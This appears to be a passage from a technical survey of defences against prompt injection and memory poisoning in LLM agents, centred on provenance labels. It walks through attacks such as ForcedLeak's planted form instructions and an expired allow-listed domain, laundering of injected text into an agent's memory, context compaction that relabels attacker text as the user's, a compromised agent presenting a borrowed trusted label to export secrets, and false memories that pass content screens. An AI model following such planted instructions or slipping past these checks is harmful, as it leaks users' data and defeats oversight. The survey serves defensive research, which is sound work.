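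*Origin Is All You Need* proposes a more drastic design, Provenance-Aware Transformers, which limits how much untrusted text can influence the rest. (The transformer is the architecture behind most language models.) The application assigns every token to one of four "rings": 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted data. The model adds a learned vector for the ring to each token's embedding. It also changes attention, the step in which the model decides how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. The score for token *i* drawing on token *j* becomes

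*a*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ).

The first part is the usual score, which the model computes from vectors *q* and *k* of length *d*. The second part depends only on the two tokens' rings. It starts at zero for most pairs, but at a large negative number, −*δ*, when a token from the user or the model attends to an untrusted one, and training can then adjust it. Each token's weight is proportional to exp(*a*ᵢⱼ), so a *δ* of 5 would shrink an untrusted token's weight to less than 1% of its normal size, before the model rescales the weights to add up to one.

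The researchers adapted existing models by first retraining each one on 105,000 general examples so that it could work with the new parts. They then trained it on about 60,000 examples, 40% of which contained injected commands for it to ignore. For comparison, they fine-tuned ordinary models to ignore injections without changing the architecture. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B. The last two rows show attacks that the researchers optimised with full access to the model's weights.

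| Test | Original model | Fine-tuning alone | Provenance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, similar to the training data | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GCG, adaptive | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| NeuExe, adaptive | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

Fine-tuning alone did almost as well on familiar attacks, so the new architecture helped mainly against unfamiliar ones. The architecture made a larger difference for Mistral-7B, where PI-Attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with fine-tuning alone and 0.03% with the new architecture. The attacker controls the words but not the ring number, so there is good reason to expect the defence to work against new wording. However, a token's ordinary attention score can still offset part of the penalty, and a few adaptive attacks succeeded.

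The attention penalty provides most of the protection. When the researchers set it to zero in the finished LLaMA model, attacks succeeded between 68% and 90% of the time, far more often than against the original model. The model had come to depend on the penalty and hadn't learned to ignore injected commands without it.

The labels in the training data are a bigger problem. Where an example contained an injected command, the researchers put only that command in ring 3 and left the rest of the document in ring 2. A real application usually knows only that the whole email came from outside. Putting the whole email in ring 3 makes the model largely ignore the refund amount along with any attack, while putting it in ring 2 does nothing to weaken the attack. If the tests used the same labelling as the training data, the labels had already picked out the attack for the model, and the near-zero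 rates are weak evidence of how it would handle a fully untrusted document.

*Origin Is All You Need* acknowledges that its method also suppresses useful material in ring 3, and suggests using more rings or combining moderate suppression with a content detector. On 805 general prompts, the new LLaMA and Qwen models did about as well as the originals or better, but the new Mistral model's answers won only 42.7% of comparisons with the original's. These prompts don't test whether a model can still use facts from an untrusted document. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the main tests didn't involve agents making tool calls.

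### What reliable tracking would look like

Enforcing labels outside the model avoids these problems, because the enforcing software can block a payment even if the model has mistaken an attacker's text for the user's. But it also blocks a lot of legitimate work. A model that reliably tracked where text came from could read an amount from an invoice without obeying a command beside it. Developers could relax some of the rules enforced outside the model if they had strong evidence that it does this reliably.

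One way to get that evidence would be to vary the label and the style separately. Researchers would write the same instruction in many styles, including those of a user, a web page and the model's own reasoning. They would present each version once as a user's message and once as tool output that the user hadn't asked the model to obey. For each style *s*, they would measure

*L*(*s*) = P(obeys | user label, *s*) − P(obeys | tool label, *s*).

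A model that reliably tracks sources would have an *L*(*s*) close to 1 for every style. A high average isn't enough, because an attacker will choose the style with the lowest value. For example, most of the agents in Ye and colleagues' study resisted plainly written commands in at least 98% of attempts, but gave in more than half the time when the same commands came with forged reasoning.

The test should also label whole documents, including the harmless parts, and require the model to use facts from them. Otherwise a model could pass by ignoring everything with an untrusted label. Attackers should be able to change everything except the label and make repeated attempts, in both single exchanges and long conversations. Researchers could run role probes before and after adding a defence. If the readings still depend mainly on style afterwards, the defence has probably taught the model to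 recognise more attacks without improving its ability to track where text comes from.

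## How untrusted material acquires a trusted label

A model that followed source labels perfectly would still obey an attacker whose text had a trusted label. CaMeL and FIDES could also let that attack through. Attackers can often get a trusted label without forging anything, because a trusted name has changed owners or the agent's own software has relabelled their text.

### A trusted domain that anyone could buy

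In July 2025 the security firm Noma found a way to steal customer records from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building business agents, and called the attack ForcedLeak. A stranger hides instructions in a field of the web form where a company's potential customers leave their details. When an employee later asks the agent to process the entry, the agent follows the instructions, looks up customer data and sends it to an outside address (The Hacker News, 2025).

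Salesforce used a list of approved domains to guard against the last step. But one of them, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma's description of it as a "trusted exfiltration channel". The list recorded the domain's name, not its owner, so data sent to a new owner would have passed the check. The form entry also looked trustworthy because it reached the agent from the company's own customer database.

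According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce deployed a fix on 8 September, six weeks after Noma's report. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* adds that Salesforce regained control of the domain. The fix was another list of trusted addresses, this time applied to everything the agents send. The limit is sensible, but somebody has to keep checking who owns each listed domain, and it doesn't stop strangers from planting instructions. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) reports that another security firm, Capsule Security, later found new injection flaws involving public forms in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

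### Tools that describe themselves

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting them. A program called a server offers the tools, and the agent's software, called the client, uses them. The server can attach four hints to each tool: whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. A client might skip the confirmation step for a tool marked as read-only.

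These hints are self-declarations, the weakest grade of declaration. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March 2026 blog post, the protocol's maintainers warn that a server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. When the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore hints from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to let each client decide how much weight to give the hints.

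A client can act on any server's warning that a tool is destructive, but it should accept a claim that a tool is harmless only from a server it already trusts. A dishonest server gains from describing a destructive tool as harmless, but not from the reverse. The protocol's defaults support this approach by treating a tool with no hints as potentially destructive and open to the outside world. The maintainers say that clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults, and that most treat the user's decision to install a server as sufficient reason to trust it.

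A client may not learn much even from honest hints. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a survey of published MCP tools, found that 26.0% had no hints and 39.9% had the same four, which describe a harmless read-only tool that deals with the outside world. Only 3.1% had a hint declaring a destructive operation. One publisher supplied much of the sample. The researchers didn't run any tools, so the survey doesn't show how many hints were false. A tool's risk also depends on what else the agent can do. An email search tool is more dangerous if the agent can also send messages to strangers. MCP's maintainers recommend network limits or a sandbox wherever a user needs a guarantee.

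### Laundering through an agent's memory

Laundering is a change, such as summarising, after which a system treats untrusted material as trusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) studies it in agents that keep notes between sessions. In one example, an agent reads a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the instruction as a note in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups. The agent finds the note, which now looks like its own work and has no link to the web page, and sends the list.

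Louck describes three forms of laundering:

- **Self-summarisation.** The agent rewrites outside text as its own note, as in the backup example.
- **Trusted-tool echo.** A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied, and the text takes on the tool's label.
- **Manufactured corroboration.** An attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that a system looking for agreement between sources accepts it.

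Laundering can go unnoticed because nothing harmful has to happen at the time. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in a test with a small model on AgentDojo, only 8.3% of attacks succeeded immediately, but the laundering rate was 99.0%. Counting only immediate successes would have made this memory look fairly safe. Writing the source into the text of each note did not stop the attacks on its own. Software also had to check the recorded source before the agent acted.

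### Malleability and Louck's three theorems

Louck ranks authority in the order untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted. A defence *D* assigns one of these levels to each item *x* in memory. Let *τ* be any sequence of the three laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some *x* and *τ*,

*D*(*τ*(*x*)) ⊐ *D*(*x*).

An attacker can raise an item's authority without the consent of the user or any trusted party. The defence is non-malleable if this is impossible for every item and every sequence.

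The theorems concern a simplified agent that writes items to memory, retrieves them and acts on them. It has three memory slots and runs for at most two sessions. Its security condition is that an untrusted item must not cause a consequential action, such as a payment, unless two independent trusted parties confirm it or the user freshly authorises that action. A model checker examined every state the agent could reach.

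1. A defence is malleable and violates the condition if it decides by an item's content, or by a record of the item's derivation that laundering can alter. The model checker's counterexample has three steps, in which the agent stores an untrusted item, paraphrases it and acts on it.
2. Without a record of each item's origin, made when the agent stores it, the condition fails.
3. With that record and the confirmation rule, the defence is non-malleable, and the condition holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

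The first theorem applies only to content checks that let some actions through, because a check that blocks everything is safe from paraphrasing. It also assumes that an attacker can always find a paraphrase that works, which is harder against some judges than others, so it doesn't show that every content check is useless. Louck tested a judge that scored each item from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, using 81 laundering attacks and 27 legitimate actions. The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest threshold tested that allowed all the legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

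The third theorem covers only this small model. Louck extends it by checking that each possible step preserves the condition, then arguing by hand that the size of the memory makes no difference. A fully computer-checked proof for memory of any size remains future work.

### Two confirmations or a fresh authorisation

Louck's own defence, TMA-NM, runs in software outside the model:

1. When an item enters memory, the software records its origin from the channel it arrived on. Items from the user or a trusted tool can trigger actions, the agent's own notes can only inform it, and untrusted items can't trigger anything.
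2. Anything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted, including a tool's output if any of the inputs were untrusted. This is the same kind of label propagation that FIDES uses.
3. Before a consequential action, the software checks whether an untrusted item supplied the important value, such as the payee. If none did, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, two independent trusted parties must confirm the value, or the user must authorise the action. The user's authorisation works once, for one tool, value and amount.

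Two parties count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities and administrators, and don't draw on the same source. A company's supplier register and its bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two services from one vendor would not.

Louck compared five defences on eight models from six developers. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent could carry out legitimate actions without asking the user.

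| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks | Legitimate actions with two confirmations | Legitimate actions without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Record of derivation | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 68% results are no better than those with no defence, but they depend heavily on how Louck represented each approach. The trust score approves an action if any supporting item looks harmless or if two items agree, which favours an attacker who launders untrusted material. The information-flow row stands for CaMeL and FIDES, but it uses a simple rule that assumes stored memory is clean, so it was bound to fail. A version of FIDES that saved its labels with each note would work much more like TMA-NM.

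The rule for derivation records trusted an item when its derivation was unclear. In a smaller test, a stricter default cut the success rate of self-summarisation from 78% to zero, but trusted-tool echo still succeeded 74% of the time. The stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action whose derivation was unclear.

Louck also reproduced four published attacks on agent memory. They succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence, 12.0% with a content judge and never with TMA-NM. In another test, TMA-NM still blocked every attack without its confirmation step, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%. The security therefore came from the origin labels, and the confirmations let the agent use outside information.

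The defence's 100% score for legitimate actions covers only those that two trusted parties had confirmed. The defence refers the rest to the user, and Louck didn't measure how often two independent sources exist in ordinary work. For the travel refund, a company might have one register of approvals and nothing to check it against.

### The label at the start

Louck's guarantee assumes that the software labels every item correctly on arrival, and ForcedLeak shows how hard this can be. Under Louck's rule, a tool's output is trusted if the tool is on an approved list and everything passed into the call was trusted. An employee's request to look up a new customer would meet the second condition, and a company might well put its own customer database on the list. The lookup would then return the stranger's form entry with a trusted label, unless the system had also tracked the entry on its way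 into the database.

The confirmation rule provides only limited protection against compromised sources. In Louck's tests, a single compromised source couldn't get a planted value approved, but two independent ones succeeded 67% of the time. Two that shared a supplier also succeeded 67% of the time when the software only counted sources, but never when it checked for a shared supplier. The software requires confirmation only when the value comes from an untrusted item. If a compromised trusted tool supplies a false account number, the payment goes ahead without confirmation.

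Louck acknowledges that the defence relocates trust instead of removing it. This is still useful because a company can list and audit its channels.

### Text that a tool decodes

The first label can be wrong when untrusted text arrives through one of the assistant's own tools, which is one problem Yocam and colleagues addressed with signed labels. In their example, a command hidden in a logo becomes readable only when a tool decodes the image, so other parts of the system may treat it as ordinary tool output. The system therefore labels the text untrusted as soon as it is decoded, using a signing key that the agent can't reach.

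A signed label wasn't enough on its own. In one test, an agent compromised by a hidden command tried to export secrets. It left out the untrusted label and presented a genuine trusted label from an unrelated, harmless tool call. A checker that looked only at the presented label allowed the export. The full system blocked it because it kept its own record of the untrusted text that had entered the agent's context. The signature was still necessary because a checker on another system, without access to this record, could otherwise accept a forged label.

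The system depends on a list of tools that decode hidden content. When an attack used a decoder missing from the list, the output received a trusted label and the attack succeeded. Putting a harmless tool on the list blocked legitimate work. Treating the output of every unlisted tool as untrusted would prevent the mistaken trusted label, but would block more legitimate work.

The rise in completed tasks from 67% to 100%, mentioned earlier, was from two tasks to three. The third was an authorised payment that used an invoice number read from an image. The payment could proceed once an authorised step had endorsed that number and logged the decision, while an attack through the same decoding tool remained blocked. This shows that a system can endorse one legitimate value without trusting everything the tool produces, but three tasks are far too few to estimate how much work endorsement would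 save in practice.

### Authorisation after a long session is compressed

An agent can also give untrusted text a trusted label within a single session. When a conversation approaches the limit of what a model can read, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a model-written summary, a process called context compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) examined this process in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded, the software inserted the summary as a user's message, so text from documents, tools and attackers ended up labeled as the user's.

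This is a problem for Progent, in which a model writes a list of permitted actions based on the user's request. The model normally writes the list once per session, which prevents the agent from doing much of what the user asks later. In sessions with two tasks, the agent completed the second in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed list and in 41 of 60 with a new list for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore tested Progent with per-request lists.

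In the main example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One of the transactions contains a planted instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user's question didn't require one. Once the session is long enough, the software compacts it into a summary, which records the blocked payment as unfinished work. At the next request, Progent treats the summary as the user's words and permits one payment to the attacker's account.

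The label itself made the difference. The new list of permissions named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary was in a user's message, but in none of 28 when the same kind of summary was labelled as tool output.

Better models don't solve this problem, because an attacker can plant a factual claim instead of an instruction. Two newer models flagged the planted instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. In another test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker's notice gave a different account number but contained no instructions. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when a newer model did. Permissions based on the user's own messages never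 allowed that payment.

Fei and colleagues prove that the total variation limit, discussed earlier for the refund case, applies to any system that receives only text. A better summary can't avoid this limit, because the information about who wrote each part has already been lost.

Their solution still lets the agent read the summary, but shows the permission-writer only the user's messages and the output of any tools the developer has chosen to trust. The software authenticates this text on arrival and copies it unchanged past the compaction. It also checks the order and number of messages, so an attacker can't replay an old request or remove a cancellation. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions.

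The next table shows the results for 40 attacked sessions after compaction. Without compaction, the agent completed 27 tasks.

| Basis for permissions | What the agent reads | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user's message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest request only | Summary as tool output | 0 | 18 |
| User's authenticated messages | Summary as a user's message | 0 | 13 |
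| User's authenticated messages | Summary as tool output | 0 | 19 |
| User's authenticated messages | User's own text, no summary | 1 | 26 |

Correcting the summary's label stopped the attacks in this test, even without authentication. But a permission-writer that sees only the latest request misses what the user said earlier, and in the rent test it did not restrict the payee in any session. The one attack in the last row had also succeeded without compaction.

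OpenAI changed Codex on 15 October 2026 so that the model reviewing its actions treats summaries as the assistant's words. When the researchers altered a saved summary to include a false request from the user, the earlier version approved 5 of 33 harmful calls and the later version approved none. Fei and colleagues built their own filter on the same principle and found that an attacker could still get past it by replaying old user messages if the agent could write to the files that store the conversation. Their authenticated version rejected the replayed messages, but it doesn't help when a user pastes in a stranger's text or asks the agent to take the payee from a document whose source nobody has verified.

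### What a signature can prove

*The Envelope Layer* (2026) points out that a message's claim about its own source is evidence only if something outside the text authenticates it, such as a verified channel or a signature. But a signature proves only what the signer knew and included.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a system that signs a receipt for each tool call, recording the tool, its inputs, whether the call succeeded, and a hash of the output (a short fingerprint that changes if the output does). These receipts can expose an agent that claims to have run a check but didn't. The system deliberately offers no way to sign a model's prose or untrusted text from a tool, since a signature might make either look more reliable than it is.

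The signature in *CONTINUITY* (2026) is narrower and only permits using one value in one place. For example, it can approve the amount on an invoice for the amount field of a payment. An attacker can't reuse that approval for a different amount or put the value in the payee field. The system also signs a list of the sources the model read, but other software has to ensure that the list is complete.

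| What the system signs | What a valid signature can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A tool receipt | The tool returned this output for these inputs | Whether the output is true, or contains a stranger's text |
| A user's message | The message came through the user's channel and nobody altered it | Whether somebody deceived the user |
| An ordered, numbered list of messages | No recorded message is missing, repeated or out of place | Anything the user said elsewhere |
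| Permission to use one value | The signer approved this value for this field | Whether the signer was right |

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a system that discards any memory record without a valid signature before the model can read it. The system didn't check tool output, so false claims of authority could still enter as fake tool output. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that proving a record belongs to a log doesn't prove that the log is a complete account of what happened.

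## How harmful material passes content checks

Content checks fail when harmful material looks harmless, which happens for three main reasons. The wording may be unlike anything in the check's training data, as when an attacker writes a familiar command backwards. The attacker may have tried many versions against the check and kept one that passed. Or the harm may depend on facts that aren't in the text, as with the forged refund approval. More training examples can help with unfamiliar wording, but they can't supply facts that are missing from the text.

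### Unfamiliar wording

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured how much a classifier depends on having seen a type of attack before. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts, about half of them attacks, and placed harmless and malicious instructions in the same positions so that the classifier couldn't tell them apart by position alone. The classifier made no mistakes on a random tenth of the training prompts, held back for testing. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test where most attacks were of types missing from the training data, mainly encoded commands and commands split into pieces. Labeling every prompt in that test an attack would have been 66.0% accurate.

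Akhi's classifier caught only 18.2% of the encoded commands, while a published classifier from ProtectAI caught all 300. But ProtectAI's classifier missed about a fifth of the plain commands placed inside or after a document, and Akhi's caught every one. The difference probably comes from their training data. When Akhi added just 24 examples of encoded and split commands to the training data, the score on part of the test rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The added examples closely resembled the test, so a real attacker's new method might take more examples to learn, and the developer would first have to find out about it.

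*When Benchmarks Lie* reports a similar gap across 18 datasets. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 on new items from its training datasets, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can score well by recognising which dataset an item came from.

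### Attackers who adapt

In adaptive testing, attackers adjust their methods to each defence. They broke twelve defences this way, most of which had looked strong on fixed tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

An agent without a separate detector relies on its model to judge what it reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition that tested this judgment. Participants wrote attacks as text that an outsider might control, such as an email or a web page. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude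 Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so even the strongest model kept failing occasionally. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker would succeed about once in every 200 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 37.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation so far and knew which action to trigger. The models also date from 2025, and most ran with their reasoning turned off. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

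The replay results also depended heavily on which model the attacks had already beaten. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones will overestimate how safe it is.

### False memories with nothing to detect

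A false statement can pass a content check even if the attacker makes no effort to disguise it. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi tested this in August 2026 on Aegis, an open-source memory system for agents. Aegis screens the content of each new memory and takes the source into account when choosing which memories to retrieve. Karunanidhi built Aegis, and nobody else has repeated the tests.

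The tests used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is somewhere in a history of about 50 conversations. Aegis stores each exchange between user and assistant as a separate memory. For each question, it retrieves 15 memories, and a language model answers using only those. The model's accuracy was 0.850 on a sample of 120 questions.

Karunanidhi then had a language model write three short exchanges per question that stated a wrong answer. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted exchanges give the number as 15. The exchanges read like ordinary conversation and reuse the question's key words. They contain no commands, and Karunanidhi didn't refine them to get past the defences. The 360 planted exchanges made up about 1.2% of all stored memories, and they cut accuracy to 0.300. For every question, all three planted exchanges reached the model,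 and one of them ranked first.

Before storing a memory, Aegis checks it in four stages:

1. It checks the memory's length and format.
2. It looks for passwords, keys, card numbers and other sensitive data.
3. It applies rules that match the typical wording of injections.
4. It asks a language model to classify certain memories, including all those from untrusted sources.

The full screen caught 83.2% of a standard set of 250 indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences chosen because they contain words common in attacks. But it refused none of the 360 false memories. When Karunanidhi loaded the genuine history for the full benchmark, the screen refused 109 of 124,462 exchanges because they contained text resembling passwords.

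The recall figure overstates how well the screen recognises injections. Of the 208 injections it caught, the second stage alone could catch 155, because they contained text that looked like passwords or keys. The screen failed on false memories for a different reason. They came from an untrusted source, so they also went to the language model, which had no way to check how many playlists the user had.

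### Ranking memories by source

Because the screen can't stop these memories, the defence has to work when Aegis retrieves them. Aegis gives each memory a score:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust + other terms.

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust depends only on the channel the memory came through. It is 0 for untrusted sources, such as web pages and tool output, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. Suppose an untrusted memory has similarity *x*, a trusted one has similarity *y*, and the other terms are equal. The untrusted memory ranks higher if

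*w*ₛ*x* > *w*ₛ*y* + 0.7*w*ₜ, which means *x* − *y* > 0.7*w*ₜ / *w*ₛ.

The default weights are 0.60 for similarity (*w*ₛ) and 0.15 for trust (*w*ₜ), so the trusted memory ranks higher only if the gap in similarity is less than 0.175. The false memories were phrased so much like the questions that their similarity scores were 0.32 higher than those of the genuine evidence. The default setting therefore made almost no difference, and accuracy was 0.317 instead of 0.300. Karunanidhi reports this as a failure of the product's own settings, which could have been predicted from the formula.

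Karunanidhi then gave trust a heavier weight, with *w*ₛ at 0.45 and *w*ₜ at 0.35. This widened the margin to 0.544, more than the attacker's advantage, and accuracy rose to 0.475. But in this test every untrusted memory was false and every trusted one was genuine, so the trust label alone was enough to tell them apart. Karunanidhi therefore built two more versions of the memory. The table shows the accuracy for all three.

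| Contents of the memory | Source ignored | Default weight | Heavier weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories untrusted, everything else trusted | 0.3000 | 0.3170 | 0.4750 |
| The same, but with many harmless untrusted memories | 0.3167 | Not tested | 0.7000 |
| No false memories, but the true evidence is untrusted | 0.8583 | Not tested | 0.0417 |

Karunanidhi treats the 0.7000 in the second row as an upper bound. About 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless, but none contained evidence for an answer, so ranking them lower removed distractions without losing any evidence.

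The third row shows the drawback of the heavier weight when untrusted sources hold the answer. The model received none of the true evidence for any of the 120 questions. It usually said it couldn't answer, which is safer than giving a false answer but no more useful. In practice, an agent may get much of its information from web pages and tools. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of the evidence came from untrusted sources, the agent would be unable to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

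The formula explains this result too. An untrusted memory that matches the question perfectly has a similarity of 1.0 and scores 0.45. A trusted memory with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.225 + 0.245 = 0.47 and ranks higher. With about 250 exchanges for each question, enough trusted memories passed this level to fill all 15 places.

The heavier weight also kept out honest evidence more effectively than false memories. False memories still took up 8.8% of the places in the first version of the memory (about 1.3 of 15), while honest evidence with the same untrusted label took none in the third version. An attacker who can guess the question can word a memory to match it, but an honest web page was written for some other purpose.

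Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this formula would both resist the attack and keep honest untrusted evidence. This is plausible, but the tests covered only two settings. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the 15 places untrusted memories can fill and reserving some for them, but hasn't built or tested this. A limit of three wouldn't have helped, because three false memories were enough to cut accuracy to 0.300. Even with a lower limit, false memories might take the reserved places from honest evidence, because they match the question better.

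*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a different formula, which multiplies each memory's similarity by a weight for its source, such as 0.7 for the user and 0.4 for a tool. The study measured how often a planted memory led the agent to give the attacker's intended response. When one false record was enough to cause the harm, the weights cut this rate only from 45.4% to 43.7%. When the attack needed several records together, the rate fell from 51.7% to 17.0%, probably because losing one record was enough to make the attack fail.

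Both studies assume that the source labels are correct. Laundering would make matters worse by giving false memories the same trust as the user's own words.

### Checking facts outside the text

The sentence "you have 15 playlists" is true for one user and false for another. As with the refund approval, even a better classifier can't tell the two cases apart because the wording is identical, but checking the user's Spotify account would show whether the sentence is true.

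Language models can recognise some false statements without looking anything up. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of judging "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" from a model's internal signals. The model still relies on information from outside the sentence, which it learned in training. It can't judge claims about a user's playlists or a supplier's new account number this way, because it didn't see those in training. Judging claims from memory is also less reliable than looking them up. *ClaimCheck* (2025) found that GPT-4o judged 53.2% of claims correctly without evidence, while a system that searched the web judged 76.4% correctly.

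Checking a claim against outside sources depends on the quality of the evidence found. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) found that fact-checking models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate when given the correct evidence instead of their own search results. On climate claims from social media, language models were less accurate with the search results than with the claim alone. A system that searches the web must also decide, once again, which sources to trust, because an attacker can publish a page that supports the false claim.

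An agent can also compare a new memory with what it already knows. Gao and colleagues tested a simple check that looks for overlap with trusted memories, conflicting details such as a different web address, and words such as "replace" or "switch". The check cut the success rate of single false records from 45.4% to 4.8%. The history in Karunanidhi's test usually contained the true answer, so such a comparison might have caught some of the false memories. But the two tests used different kinds of falsehood. One of Gao and colleagues' examples gives "deploy.attacker.com" as the new location of a company's software, which is much easier to spot than a wrong number of playlists.

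Comparing memories can reveal a conflict, but not which statement is right. If a user really has deleted five playlists, saying so will contradict an older memory, and the agent should believe the newer statement. To tell this from an attack, the agent may need to know whether the new statement came from the user or from a web page.

The comparison worked less well when the harm appeared only later. In another of Gao and colleagues' examples, an attacker mentions in separate messages that a company has two systems for releasing software, that the newer one is faster, and that its address is "deploy.attacker.com". Each statement looks harmless alone, but together they can lead the agent to send the company's software to the attacker. Attacks split up like this still succeeded 22.5% of the time. The rate was 27.8% for memories that caused harm only in a particular situation, such as an instruction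 to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address. A check that runs when the agent stores a memory can't take into account which other memories the agent will later combine with it, or what the user will ask.

### What attack success rate leaves out

Researchers usually judge a defence by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve what the attacker wanted. In Karunanidhi's tests, this would be how often the model gave the planted answer. If false memories led the model to give no answer or a different wrong one, the attack would count as a failure even though the memory had become less useful.

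Karunanidhi instead reports the share of the memory's usefulness that survives an attack, calculated as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without one. For the undefended memory, this is 0.300 / 0.850, or 35%. Comparing accuracy with and without a defence also shows how much accuracy the defence loses when there is no attack. The memory whose true evidence was untrusted contained no false statements, so no attack could succeed, but the heavier weight made it almost useless.

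Gao and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with a deliberately extreme defence that rejects every new memory. Attacks succeeded only 3.7% of the time, a lower rate than with any practical defence overall. But when a task depended on a legitimate update, the agent got it right only 2.2% of the time. Their main results don't show how often the comparison check rejects legitimate updates. Agents using the check answered 93.7% of ordinary questions correctly, but the background information for those questions entered memory unchecked.

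Attack success rate can also miss harm that comes later, as with laundered memories. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email falsely claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference could leak every later invoice too. They planted text once in each of 155 series of tasks and counted how often it affected later sessions. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable. The attacks worked better when a language model rewrote the planted text to suit each memory system.

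## Choosing training data by origin and by content

Removing something a model learned in training is much harder than deleting a false memory from an agent's notes, so developers try to keep harmful material out of the training data. Knowing where a document came from helps mostly against poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents that change how the model behaves. Reading the document helps mostly against accurate text that teaches dangerous skills, such as how to make a virus spread more easily.

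### How developers assemble a training set

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers typically build this body of text in four steps:

1. They choose sources. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or from a dataset that somebody has already cleaned, such as FineWeb. Developers can also accept or block particular sites and check licences, although a licence covers permission to use a text, not its safety.
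2. Software removes duplicates and applies simple rules, for instance to discard pages in the wrong language.
3. Classifiers score each remaining document for quality or harmful content, and the software drops those on the wrong side of a threshold.
4. For the last part of pretraining, often called annealing, developers add a smaller set of better documents, such as scientific papers and encyclopedia articles.

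The developers who built RedSage, a cybersecurity model, chose its training data by both content and origin. According to *RedSage* (2026), they filtered FineWeb for cybersecurity text and ended up with a web corpus of about 52 million documents. They then added about 459,000 documents from cybersecurity sources they trusted.

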